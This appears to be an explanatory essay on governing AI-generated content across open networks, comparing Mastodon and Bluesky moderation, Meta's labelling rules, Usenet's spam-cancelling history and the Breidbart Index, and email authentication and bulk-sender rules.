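# Governing AI-generated content on open protocols that no single company controls

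## Where an open network can be governed

An open protocol is a published set of rules for exchanging data that anyone may implement without one owner's permission. Email, podcasts, the old discussion system Usenet, and the newer social networks Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr all run on open protocols. Anyone can write a new mail program, for example, and exchange messages with people who use other programs. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, an essay for the engineers who design protocols, counts this freedom among the internet's defining features. It contrasts email, which has many interoperable providers, with the many current platforms that are each run by a single company and have no interoperable alternative.

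Generated content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or mainly by an AI model. When a generated video appears on Facebook or TikTok, the company that owns the network can label it, show it to fewer people or delete it for everyone. Nobody has that power over a whole open network, because copies of the video sit on machines that belong to different people and run under different rules. Those people still govern what passes through their own machines, at particular points between author and reader.

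### One post, from author to reader

Mastodon servers exchange posts through a protocol named ActivityPub. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, issued it as a Recommendation in January 2018, according to Dublin Core's *ActivityPub*. An early draft, W3C's *ActivityPub* (2016), describes two protocols. One connects a client, the app through which a user reads and posts, to a server. The other connects servers to each other, so that people with accounts on different servers can follow and answer one another.

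*ActivityPub* gives the example of two friends, Alyssa and Ben, whose accounts are on different servers. Alyssa writes Ben a note asking whether he has finished a book she lent him. Her client sends the note to her server, with her account as the author and Ben's as the addressee. Her server finds the address of Ben's inbox in his profile record and delivers the note there. Ben's client then fetches it from his server.

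Suppose that Alyssa had addressed the note to the public. Her server would send it to every server where she has followers, and each would keep its own copy. An index might also pick it up. Indexes, such as podcast directories and search engines for posts, collect content from many servers so that people can search it, rank it or see it in one place. A stranger could find the note through the index and read it in an app written by a company that neither Alyssa nor her server's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) has dealt with. If she later deletes the note, the other copies disappear only where the servers holding them act on the deletion notice.

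### The points of control

A point of control is a place in the network where someone can refuse, filter, label or stop paying for content. Alyssa's post passes through five of them: identity, hosting, exchange between servers, indexing and the client. People who control funding can also influence it from outside.

An open network can be governed first through a user's identity. On some networks, her account name contains the domain name of her server, so the server's operator can suspend the account. The operator's domain name depends in turn on the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, whose single root Nottingham gives as an example of a function that has to be central. Other networks tie identity to a cryptographic key that the user holds and no operator can cancel. Authentication also works at this point. It proves that a message came from a given domain, key or account, but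 not that a human wrote it, so a spammer who owns a domain can authenticate a million generated emails.

Hosting is the most direct point of control, since the operator who stores a post can delete it. Operators also depend on suppliers. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, mention that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, shut down in May 2025 after it lost a critical service provider. That was an ordinary website, but a volunteer's server on an open network also needs a data centre and an internet connection.

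When servers exchange posts, Ben's operator can refuse Alyssa's note or everything from her server. On Mastodon, blocking a server hides its posts from the blocking server's own users, as Friedl and Morgan (2024) explain in *Decentralised content moderation*. No higher authority can ban a server or impose a policy on all of them. The effect of a block therefore depends on how many users the blocking server has. Nottingham observes that when a large email provider decides that a small one's mail is unwanted, the small provider has little recourse.

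An index can leave a post out or rank it low. The poster's followers still receive it, but strangers will seldom come across it. If most readers rely on the same index, its owner has nearly as much power over discovery as a platform, and Nottingham warns that efforts to decentralise a function often just move the centralisation elsewhere. A client affects only what its own user sees. It can hide a post, blur it or put a warning on it, and on Bluesky it can act on labels that independent services publish. Because clients can differ in how they treat a post, it may carry a warning in one app but not in another.

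Advertisers, payment companies and subscription services can reduce the motive for publishing generated content by declining to pay for it, even when they would not try to remove it. Gao and colleagues report that Medium, a publishing platform, lets its writers post AI-written stories but bars those stories from its paid programme. This can discourage people who publish for profit, but not someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner.

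The effect of any of these decisions depends partly on how easily its target can leave. Friedl and Morgan measure how decentralised moderation is by ease of exit, the number of parties with authority over an item, and those parties' independence from anyone above them. Being able to leave protects an ordinary user from a bad operator, though she may lose her followers when she moves. An automated account probably has much less to lose, since a program can open a new account as easily as it opened the last one.

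### What one company can do on a network it owns

On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that AI-generated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram must carry a label if they look or sound real. Posts without the label no longer qualify for recommendations, which show posts to people who do not follow the account, according to Lacsina in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?*. Meta can stop recommending an account altogether if it repeatedly breaks the rule, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Meta notifies the creator of an unlabelled post, who can restore its eligibility by adding the label or can ask for a review. Cartoons, animations and minor AI edits need no label. Labelling does not itself reduce a post's visibility, according to Sunnetci (2026) in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated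 posts without labels*.

The main change is in how images are treated. Meta's earlier guidance required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images, and gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of something that needed no label. Instagram had already tightened its rules for whole accounts in September. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* describes how accounts built around an AI persona had to declare it or become "non-recommendable", which also reduces what they can earn.

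Meta can do all this because it controls every part of these two services. It issues the account, stores the file, ranks the feed, writes the app and pays the creator. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked Meta to put its label on all identical copies of an item. An open network has no single company that could be asked to do this. Meta can also measure how often its labels appear. According to its *Labeling AI Content*, Meta counts a label view each time the "AI info" label appears on a user's screen. No operator of a Mastodon server could compile that figure for the whole network, because other people run the apps that display the posts.

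Detection is still unreliable. Meta concedes that its systems cannot identify every generated item, and Instagram added that they "may not always get this right". Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects stricter enforcement to produce more false positives. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, citing its repeated failure to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. A company that owns its network can enforce even a mistaken decision across all of it.

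Meta is stricter than most. Gao and colleagues examined 40 popular social platforms, collecting 2,518 web pages between April and June 2025 and analysing 431 relevant passages. They found that 27 platforms had explicit rules on how users may post and share generated content, while the other 13 left it to their general policies. The rules fell into six approaches:

| Approach | Platforms (of 27) |
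|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to generated content | 25 |
| Require, encourage or apply disclosure labels | 18 |
| Give users information, labelling tools or feed controls | 17 |
| Control the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limit earnings from generated content | 6 |
| Restrict posting beyond the existing rules | 5 |

The strictest platforms tend to be those that sell human expertise or creativity. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and the review site Yelp forbid AI-generated contributions. Large general platforms mostly accept them and ask for disclosure when they look real. Only nine platforms define AI-generated content, and their definitions differ. TikTok's includes any image, video or audio that AI generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv's covers only work in which AI did all or most of the production. Only Pinterest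 and Vimeo let people appeal when their own work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

The study records platforms' stated policies, and Gao and colleagues caution that practice may differ. The sample also leans towards company-owned services, and includes Bluesky but no Mastodon server. Still, the most common approach, taken by 25 platforms, was to add generated content to rules that already bound all their users. An open network has no rules that bind everyone, so each operator has to write its own, which apply only to the people on that server.

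### Four harms

The platforms' rules and the recent reporting on them point to four kinds of harm, which recur on the open networks as well.

Mass-produced filler and spam are the most ordinary problem. When text, images and audio cost almost nothing to make, a publisher can profit from items that hardly anyone finishes. Harrison Dupré describes Meta's services as loaded with fake veterans, faith healers and viking rockers. One such item may do little damage, but thousands bury other people's work and take up the time of whoever has to sort through them.

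Impersonation and cloning don't require a large volume of content, since one convincing copy of a singer's voice or a manager's face may be enough. Gao and colleagues note that YouTube has developed technology to find songs that simulate its partners' singing voices. SoundCloud explicitly names AI in its ban on impersonation.

A third harm is sexual deepfakes (realistic generated or altered images of real people, made without their consent) and sexual images of children. Reddit forbids both nude images of real people made with apps and links to those apps. Even one copy on a small server does serious harm, and the law may hold the server's operator responsible for storing it.

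Undisclosed synthetic media is realistic material that people mistake for a recording of a real event. YouTube's test is whether a viewer could easily mistake it for a real person, place, scene or event. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) examines AI-made health disinformation on Facebook in Czechia and describes Meta as moving from removing such material towards labelling it and leaving more of the judgement to users.

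These categories can overlap, as an unlabelled video of a cloned politician belongs to two of them, but their difference in scale matters more in practice. Controls that need a person to review each item fail first against filler, and open networks often have few reviewers. Friedl and Morgan point out that community moderators tend to lack funding and the system-wide data that would expose a coordinated infiltration by bots.

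### Why showing origin and stopping abuse are different tasks

Provenance is evidence of who or what made an item and how it later changed. Abuse control consists of measures that stop or limit harmful distribution, regardless of who or what made the content. Either can succeed completely while the other fails, though policies on AI tend to conflate them.

If someone uses an AI model to make a sexual video of a colleague, posting it with an accurate label does not reduce the harm to the colleague. YouTube allows for such cases by stating that it will remove some synthetic media "regardless of labeling". Other AI content is harmless even when its provenance is incomplete, such as a holiday photograph posted without mentioning that an AI tool removed a lamp post. In 2024, Meta put its "Made with AI" label on images with only minor edits, which surprised the people who had posted them. Meta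 changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

Provenance also depends heavily on cooperation. Nine of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied look for signals that the generating tool attached to the file, and those signals are missing if the tool never added them or someone removed them. Spammers have no reason to label their posts. Abuse control can work without labels, because an operator can block a server that sends ten thousand near-identical posts an hour without knowing what wrote them.

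How much provenance helps depends on the harm. An accurate label is most of the remedy for undisclosed synthetic media, because the harm is that people are mistaken about its origin. Provenance helps somewhat against impersonation if fans can check which account belongs to a singer. It also helps somewhat against filler if readers can use labels to filter it out, as on Pixiv, where users can hide AI-generated work from their search results. It matters least for sexual images of children, because an operator who finds one has the same reason to remove it whether a camera or a model produced it.

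## Usenet and the limits of cancelling spam

Usenet is a worldwide discussion system that three graduate students, Tom Truscott, Jim Ellis and Steven Bellovin, designed in 1979 to carry messages between universities. Its operators had to control mass posting almost thirty years before language models made text nearly free to produce. Because no one owned the network, they worked out a shared way of counting copies. This method held back a good deal of spam in the 1990s, but only because the spam was so repetitive.

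### How a post travelled

People post to newsgroups, discussion groups such as comp.lang.c (the C programming language) or rec.arts.sf (science fiction). Readers connect to a news server, whose operator arranges with a few others to swap new posts. When a server receives a post it has not seen, it keeps a copy and offers the post to its neighbours, which do the same, until nearly every server that carries the group has a copy. To keep posts from circulating forever, the designers gave each one a unique identifier, so that servers could drop duplicates, and a path line listing the machines it had passed through, so that no server sent it back to one of them (Bellovin 2023, *Netnews*).

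Usenet servers still pass posts to their neighbours, so the same post can reach a server by several routes. On 21 and 22 August 2026, mb-net, a small server whose readers mostly use German-language groups, turned down about 80% of the posts its neighbours offered, normally because it already had a copy. Ford (2026) points out in *UseNet and Democratization*, a university course handout, that no government or company could suppress a post without cutting every route at once. An operator could decide only which groups to carry, which neighbours to exchange posts with and what to delete from their own server.

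Most newsgroups are unmoderated, so posts go straight out to the network. In a moderated group, posts go by email to a moderator, who sends the acceptable ones on to a news server. In *Federation and Moderation*, Lucas and Miller, who sit on the board that looks after Usenet's main worldwide groups, credit this arrangement with a huge reduction in spam and abuse. They also warn that a group is stuck if its moderator stops answering email. Friedl and Morgan add that most people who created groups decided against prior approval because of this bottleneck.

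The name and address on a Usenet post are whatever the user's software puts there. This makes it easy to move between servers, since no server owns the account name, but it also lets anyone post under someone else's name.

For the first decade or so this did little damage. Nearly everyone on Usenet had an account through a university or an employer, and Bellovin thinks they behaved because someone above them could complain. When he joined Bell Labs, less than three years after the network started, a manager three levels above him greeted him by mentioning his "flames", his angry Usenet posts.

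### The Green Card posting

On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married lawyers from Arizona, advertised their help with the US "Green Card" lottery, a draw for permanent residence, in thousands of newsgroups. Techdirt's *Usenet Has To Figure Out How To Deal With Spam* puts the number at 5,500 groups, and Ford at roughly 6,000. A programmer they had hired wrote a script that posted a separate copy to each group. If they had cross-posted, sending one article addressed to many groups, most reading programs would have marked it as read everywhere once a user had seen it. Because the copies were separate, users saw the advertisement again in every group they opened.

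Readers sent so many furious emails that the mail computer at the couple's provider, Internet Direct, crashed repeatedly. The company closed their account after three days. Netcom, another provider, cancelled Canter's account too, citing his stated plan to continue. But the couple could always buy access from another provider, and the advertisement had cost them very little. They later claimed that it brought in more than $100,000, and they founded a company to do the same for other advertisers.

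In June they ran the script again. Arnt Gulbrandsen, a Norwegian programmer, wrote two days later that he had "hacked together a canceller in about a minute" and had it working within the hour. Ford calls it the first cancelbot.

### Counting copies

A cancel message is an instruction to delete an earlier post. It spreads from server to server like any other post, and each server that honours it deletes its own copy. The original Usenet software had no cancel messages. B-news, which soon replaced it, introduced them, partly because users needed a way to withdraw their own posts. Since nobody could check who had sent a message, anyone could cancel anyone else's post by forging the author's name, and programs called cancelbots did this automatically.

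Ford's claim that the cancelbot exploited the same lack of authentication that had made the spam possible seems only half right, because Canter and Siegel advertised under their own names. Proof of identity would have stopped Gulbrandsen's program but not their script. Bellovin notes in *The Early History of Usenet, Part VI* (2019) that people with worse motives than fighting spam also had cancelbots.

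The volunteers who cancelled spam therefore needed a rule that other operators would accept. Skirvin and Lewis (1998), in *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines*, set out the consensus. They defined the offence as posting too many copies of a "substantively identical article", and measured it with a formula by Seth Breidbart. If a poster sends k copies, and copy number i goes to nᵢ groups, the Breidbart Index is

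BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Volunteers scored each copy of a message by the square root of the number of newsgroups it was sent to, so one copy sent to nine groups and another sent to sixteen scored 3 + 4 = 7. When the total reached 20 within 45 days, they treated the copies as spam and cancelled them, along with any that followed, unless the poster publicly promised to stop.

The square root makes cross-posting count less than posting separate copies, because a cross-posted article takes up disk space once and a reader usually sees it once. Twenty separate copies reach the threshold, and so do seven copies that each go to ten groups (7 × √10 ≈ 22). A single article would have to go to 400 groups to reach it, which Usenet's software does not allow.

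The Green Card lawyers posted their advertisement separately to about 5,500 groups, so it scores 5,500 × √1 = 5,500, or 275 times the threshold. If they had sent 550 copies to ten groups each, they would have reached as many groups but scored 550 × √10 ≈ 1,739. Either campaign would have qualified for cancelling almost as soon as it began.

Skirvin and Lewis insist that a message's content has no bearing on whether it is cancelled as spam, so an appeal for a good cause counts exactly as an advertisement does. This approach suited a network with no common rules, because operators who would never have agreed on what was offensive could agree on a numerical threshold. Operators could also set their servers to ignore cancels, and the administrators of a whole family of groups could opt out. The count did not require knowing who the poster was. According to the Jargon File's *Breidbart Index*,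 copies by different authors could add up to one score, as happened with the pyramid scheme "Make Money Fast".

### Posts that are all different

If a spammer today sent 5,500 generated posts, one to each of 5,500 groups and each in different words, every post would count separately and score √1 = 1. Cross-posting each post to 100 groups would raise its score only to 10. Since no single article can reach 20, a campaign of any size would never qualify for cancelling if no two of its articles counted as the same. This is an inference from the definition of the index, not a finding from Usenet traffic.

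It is weaker where the posts sell something. Skirvin and Lewis count articles as substantively identical if they advertise the same service, even when the wording differs, and they also consider the signature. A volunteer who recognised 5,500 rewritten Green Card advertisements could still give them a score of 5,500. But somebody would have to read enough of them to see what they had in common, and counting was largely meant to avoid that work.

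Generated posts that sell nothing are harder to detect, because small talk, invented testimony or abuse of one person may not share a product, phrase or signature. Usenet had a similar problem in 1998 and 1999, when someone flooded a newsgroup that discussed Scientology with more than a million forged articles that made its regular members look like racists. The forgeries sold nothing but could still make a group nearly unusable.

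Cleanfeed, a filter that server operators install to reject spam on arrival, computes a digital fingerprint of each article's text and rejects articles whose fingerprint turns up too often. Changing one word produces a different fingerprint, though a person would still recognize the message as the same. Spammers have long known this, and Cleanfeed has other checks to catch them. Mixmin's documentation of the program's settings describes one that compares the sender, subject and number of lines to catch spam that evades the fingerprint. Another, according to *redhat man page for cleanfeed*, looks for articles of the same size coming from the same machine within a short time.

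This last check now seems to account for most rejections. In mb-net's log for August 2026, tests for repeated posting produced about 95% of the filter's rejections. Nearly all of those came from the check on machine and size, and only about 3% of rejections came from the text fingerprint. The log records only one reason for each rejection, so some of the other posts may also have had identical text, and it doesn't record who or what wrote them. Still, identical wording was already a minor signal on that server. A program that writes thousands of different posts can easily vary their length as well, and a spammer with access to many machines can spread the posts across them, which would leave an operator with little repetition to count.

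Prior approval does not have this weakness, because a moderator reads each post and can reject a dull or dishonest one without finding a duplicate. It is limited instead by the moderator's time. Commercial providers have begun to use AI to screen posts. *Usenet Feed Size* (2026), by NewsDemon, a company that sells access to Usenet, mentions an "AI-driven filtering system" that removes spam before storage, but gives no figures for how much spam the system catches or how often it is wrong.

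### The Usenet Death Penalty

Operators could also act against the provider that spam came from. Under a Usenet Death Penalty, they agreed to cancel or refuse all its posts, including those from honest customers, until it dealt with its spammers. Mastodon operators do something similar when they defederate from a server.

In 1997 a loose coalition of administrators imposed the penalty on UUNET, which described itself as the world's largest internet provider. CNN's *Spamming leads to UUNET 'death penalty'* (1997) reported that the penalty took effect on Friday 1 August and applied to UUNET's dial-up accounts. The coalition said it would cancel all traffic from those accounts until further notice. The following Tuesday, UUNET (1997) announced new measures to make spamming harder and to trace its source. The administrators lifted the penalty within a week, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam.

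It is unclear how much of that decrease UUNET caused. In *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), the group's spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, credited the company's measures, restraint by its customers, heavy cancelling and filtering elsewhere, and the move of some spammers to other services. The spammers who moved shifted the problem to other providers.

Later cases suggest that the threat alone could be enough to make a provider act. Excite@Home, an American broadband company, avoided a penalty in January 2000 by cleaning up. The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000) reported an early estimate that its spam had fallen to a tenth of the previous week's level. The administrators warned that they would impose the penalty without notice if the abuse returned within a month. In May 2002, six days before its own penalty was due to start, the British service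 blueyonder stopped its subscribers' posts from spreading to other providers, according to The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002). The administrators then withdrew the penalty.

The penalty works better than the Breidbart Index against generated posts because an operator can refuse a provider's posts without comparing any texts. But it blocks all of a provider's users because of a few, and the pressure works only on providers that care about being blocked.

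Cancelling spam had made some internet providers less concerned about it. In 1998 the volunteers stopped cancelling for a time because too many providers had come to "rely on us to clean up their messes", as Chris Lewis, who co-wrote the spam thresholds, put it in InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*. Servers that used NoCeM had some protection during the strike. NoCeM is a system of published spam lists that each operator can choose to act on, so nobody has to forge a cancel in someone else's name. mb-net was still receiving such lists in 2026.

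Google was able to leave Usenet. Its Google Groups service had let people read and write Usenet posts through a web page. In October 2023, operators called for a death penalty against it over persistent spam and unanswered complaints, according to doc.surf's *Usenet death penalty*. That December Google announced its withdrawal, and on 22 February 2024 it stopped accepting new Usenet posts and exchanging them with other servers. McGuire (2026), in *net news*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, attributes the decision to pressure from the rest of Usenet. In its notice to users, Google blamed a fall in legitimate activity and the amount of spam and file sharing on the network. Both explanations could be true, and the withdrawal closed one large entry point for spam.

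### Why the discussion moved elsewhere

By volume, Usenet has never declined. NewsDemon's *Usenet Newsgroup Feed Size* lists the daily traffic for each year, and dividing the data by the number of posts gives the average size of a post:

| Year | Data per day | Posts per day | Average post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 12 GiB | 554,000 | 23 KB |
| 2000 | 82 GiB | 858,000 | 103 KB |
| 2002 | 257 GiB | 1.48 million | 186 KB |
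| 2004 | 969 GiB | 3.30 million | 315 KB |
| 2008 | 3.07 TiB | 10.13 million | 333 KB |

A written post takes up only a few kilobytes. Most of the feed is binary traffic, which is music, films and other files that people encode as text and split across many posts. NewsDemon now estimates the whole feed at about 500 terabytes a day, over 95% of it binary, compared with the 196 TiB that Bellovin quotes for February 2023. The company's figures are rough (its two pages give estimates for the mid-2000s that differ severalfold), but the feed is clearly growing.

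The text discussion is tiny by comparison. Shein (2021), in *USENET peers?!*, quotes another operator who was receiving 50 to 70 megabytes a day in text-only groups. mb-net, which does not carry every group, received 12,028 articles totaling 44.3 megabytes in one day in August 2026. Ford puts Usenet's readership in the millions in the early 1990s.

Ford argues that spam was the decisive cause of Usenet's decline, though he admits that he was a participant and may be biased. In his account, everyone knew after 1994 that posting to every group was free, and finding anything worthwhile took more effort each year until people gave up. He cites as evidence a count of books with "Usenet" in the title, which peaked in 1995. He calls the measure crude, and it probably reflects publishers' interest in the web more than the number of people posting.

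Italian data point to a later date. *Testimole-Conversational* (Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti, 2026) collects 90 million Italian Usenet messages and 470 million from web forums, covering 1996 to 2024. Newsgroups and dial-up bulletin boards were the main places for online discussion in Italy from the late 1990s into the early 2000s. Forums overtook Usenet only around 2004, ten years after the Green Card posting, so spam clearly did not drive Italians off Usenet in the 1990s. Italy came late to Usenet, which may explain part of the delay. Its groups also had firmer rules than most. A volunteer committee required each new group to have a charter, allowed cross-posting to at most ten groups, confined files to designated groups and experimented with automatic moderation.

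Flame wars explain the timing even less well, since people were flaming each other by 1981 and the network grew for years afterwards. The arrival of strangers in large numbers is a better explanation. New students had arrived every autumn and learned the customs from people who outnumbered them. In March 1994 America Online, then the largest consumer online service in the United States, opened Usenet to all its subscribers, and newcomers began arriving all year round. Ford draws on work by Peter Kollock and Marc Smith, who treated Usenet as a commons in which the shared resource was attention. Ridicule and killfiles, which are lists of authors or phrases that a client hides, had been adequate in a group of regulars who knew one another, but ridicule works only on people who care what the group thinks, and a killfile protects only the reader who keeps it.

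Ford denies that Usenet failed to scale technically, and the 500 terabytes show that this is right for the network as a whole. But Bellovin finds that most individual sites could no longer handle the load. The cost of handling it would have mattered most to universities and internet providers that offered Usenet as a free extra, and it gave them a reason to drop the service regardless of the state of the discussions.

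In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, gave US providers another reason to drop Usenet. After he investigated sexual images of children in newsgroups, Verizon and Sprint agreed to drop large parts of Usenet, and Time Warner Cable dropped all of it. AT&T closed its service in 2009. Many subscribers lost the Usenet access that came with their internet connection, which must have reduced the number of new participants. But if the Italian pattern held elsewhere, web forums had overtaken Usenet about four years before Cuomo acted, and Ford also rejects legal pressure as the cause of the decline. Google's departure came later still. A second contributor to *net news* says that unchecked spam from Google Groups "basically killed the remaining text feeds", but little of Usenet was left by then.

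The remaining explanation for Usenet's decline, competition from web forums, is hard to separate from spam. Ford gives competition from centralised services a minor role at most because the web was tiny in 1994, but it was no longer tiny in 2004. Bellovin gives such services more weight, naming America Online, web chatrooms and later the social networks, which were easier to use. Forums also had administrators who could require registration, delete a post for everyone and ban its author, so part of their appeal was that they could deal with spam. Most likely, spam and newcomers wore down Usenet's unmoderated groups during the 1990s, and people left in large numbers once the web offered them places that controlled who could post.

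### Why the designers left governance open

Truscott, Ellis and Bellovin foresaw abuse. In their public announcement in 1980, they asked who would be responsible when something bad happened, and answered "Not us!" They also decided against forming a committee until people were using the network and knew its real problems.

Usenet's designers considered authentication and decided against it. They had read that public-key cryptography could show that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but they knew of no way to establish which key belonged to which site. Having each site vouch for its neighbours would not have secured the system either, because a forger could simply claim that a post came from several hops away. Any knowledgeable user could also bypass the Usenet program and hand a message straight to the next machine. Bellovin, one of the designers, still thinks they were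 right to do nothing, since fake security would have been worse than none. He is more critical of their forecast of one or two articles a day from at most a hundred sites.

*The Early History of Usenet, Part X* (2020) gives a deeper reason. Cryptography enforces policies, and the designers did not know what the policies should be or who should enforce them. The closest Usenet came to having a government was the "Backbone Cabal", a group of administrators at the sites that relayed the most traffic. In 1987 they reorganised all the newsgroups. When they refused to create groups about sex and drugs, Brian Reid and John Gilmore set up alt.*, a separate hierarchy where nobody needed permission to create a group. Enough servers carried it to make it permanent. The Cabal later dissolved amid complaints that it lacked legitimacy, and the voting scheme for new groups proved easy to abuse.

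Bellovin doubts that better technology would solve the problem now. Software could easily limit people to cancelling their own posts, but spam-fighters would then need some other authority to remove anyone else's. A group of trustees could hold that power jointly, with software that acted only when enough of them agreed. But somebody would have to choose the trustees, and he sees no obvious electorate. Every user or every operator could vote, perhaps with more votes for sites that relay more traffic. Weighting votes that way would return control to the people who had run the Cabal.

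## Email, where authentication and reputation held

Email is as open as Usenet. Anyone with a domain name and a mail server can write to any address for almost nothing, and spammers have exploited this since the 1990s. Yet banks, schools and employers still rely on email, while little is left of Usenet's discussions.

Email fared better than Usenet partly because of the route its messages take. Usenet servers pass a post from neighbour to neighbour, so most operators never deal with the machine it came from. An email normally goes straight from the sender's provider to the recipient's, so the receiving operator sees the internet (IP) address of the connecting machine and can refuse the message without anyone else's agreement. A refused message leaves no copies on other people's servers, so email does not need cancel messages. Receivers also began to keep records on senders, which required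 a reliable way to tell senders apart.

### One message, check by check

Suppose a town library emails a reader with a Gmail address to say that her book is overdue. The library's server connects to Google's and offers the message for delivery.

Google's server checks the connecting machine against the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. The list sits in the Domain Name System (DNS), where any server can look it up. A forger's rented machine is not on the library's list, so it fails the check. But SPF checks the return address that the two servers exchange, which readers seldom see. A forger can put his own domain there, pass the check and still write the library's name in the From line.

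*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a scan of 12 million domains, found SPF records on 56.5% of them. Some owners protect domains that send no mail by publishing an SPF record that authorizes no senders.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the library's server signs the message with a private key, and Google's server verifies the signature with a public key from the library's DNS records. A valid signature shows that the holder of the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signature usually survives forwarding, whereas SPF usually fails because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list. But a forger can still produce a valid signature with a key for his own domain.

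The third check, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), ties the other two to the From line. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain shown there. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. "None" asks for no action, "quarantine" usually sends them to the spam folder, and "reject" blocks them. Receivers send the owner reports, which can reveal a forger or an office server the owner had forgotten.

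DMARC can also block legitimate mail. Yahoo's *FAQs* acknowledge that its "reject" policy interferes with some long-standing, authorised uses of its customers' addresses. Google does not require the domain in the "From" address to match the authenticated domain for forwarded messages or mailing lists.

Companies developed DMARC outside the formal standards process, and for years it had no official standing. On 20 May 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, published a new version. The core document, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), is RFC 9989. It is a Proposed Standard, which the security company Red Sift explains is the first step on the IETF's standards track. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), receivers now find an organisation's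 main domain by searching up through the DNS instead of consulting a separate list, and owners can set a policy for subdomains that do not exist. A successor to DKIM is still in draft.

### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass proves that a message came through a server, or was signed with a key, that the domain's owner authorised. The owner may still be a fraudster, or a thief may be using an honest owner's account. A DKIM signature covers a message's text but, unlike the signed records that some cameras and image tools attach to media, does not describe how the text was produced.

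Phishing emails often pass authentication. The security company Darktrace detected more than 32 million in 2025, and 70% passed DMARC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. Darktrace's *Beyond DMARC* explains that attackers often register domains that resemble a real company's, or take over a real account and write from it. Others open a free account. In Baker and Cartier (2026), *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)*, published by the training company Hoxhunt, Gmail addresses account for 20% of the malicious emails sent in 2025.

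A DMARC failure is also weak evidence. DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* (2026) reports the internet company Cloudflare's finding that nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed, and attributes many of the failures to legitimate senders. The rate varies greatly with the sample, and TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts the pass rate at 89%.

### Reputation, blocklists and filters

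Authentication is most useful as a foundation for reputation. Once the library's mail reliably carries its domain, a receiver can build up a history for that domain, and forgers can't exploit or damage that history. Yahoo considers the records of the IP address, the domain, the sender, the links in the message and the server's wider network. Readers add to these records when they mark messages as spam. Yahoo seldom sends mail to the spam folder for poor reputation alone. It combines reputation with other signs, such as disguised links.

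Operators who see too little mail to judge every sender can use blocklists, which are shared lists of servers or domains that others may refuse. The non-profit Spamhaus publishes some of the best known. A receiving server looks up the connecting IP address through the DNS, and any answer means Spamhaus has listed it. Its lists cover known spam sources, hijacked computers, domains that appear in spam, and address ranges, such as home broadband, that should not send mail directly. Each operator decides what to do about a listing, as Usenet operators did with NoCeM lists.

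Content filters then examine the wording, links and attachments. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Google said Gmail's defences stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At that rate, up to about 15 million a day would still get through.

Engineers also proposed requiring senders to use a small amount of computing time for each message, an idea that Nostr later adopted. The large email providers relied on senders' reputations instead, and from 2024 they set public conditions for keeping a good reputation.

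### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo began enforcing new rules for bulk mail in February 2024. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 for its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | "A significant volume", with no figure | 5,000 or more messages a day to consumer accounts |
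| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record | DMARC must pass | SPF and DKIM must both pass, with a DMARC record |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No figure stated |

According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, mail from all of a domain's subdomains counts toward the threshold, and a domain that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. Google and Yahoo also require a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing mail. All three accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a domain can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries. Valimail (2026), which sells DMARC services, found that the share of domains with an enforced policy had stalled at 42%.

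The complaint rate is the share of a sender's messages that readers report as spam. For a domain that sends 5,000 messages a day to Gmail, 0.1% is five complaints and 0.3% is fifteen. Bulk senders above 0.3% cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below it for seven days in a row. Yahoo's Marcel Becker told Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, that 0.3% was already an industry norm and that a sender who stays above it is probably already in serious trouble.

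This measure works much better on generated text than Usenet's count of copies did, because it does not depend on the wording. If a spammer sends 5,000 different advertisements from one domain, complaints about any of them raise the same complaint rate. The spammer can stay under the threshold by sending 4,000 messages a day from each of 25 domains, but the extra domains cost money and each starts without a good record. Only about 5% of the phishing that Darktrace detected in 2025 came from newly created domains.

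The providers have become stricter. Microsoft first planned to send non-compliant bulk mail to the junk folder, but then decided to reject it to avoid confusion among senders and recipients about where it had gone, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Google has also been increasing temporary and permanent rejections since November 2025.

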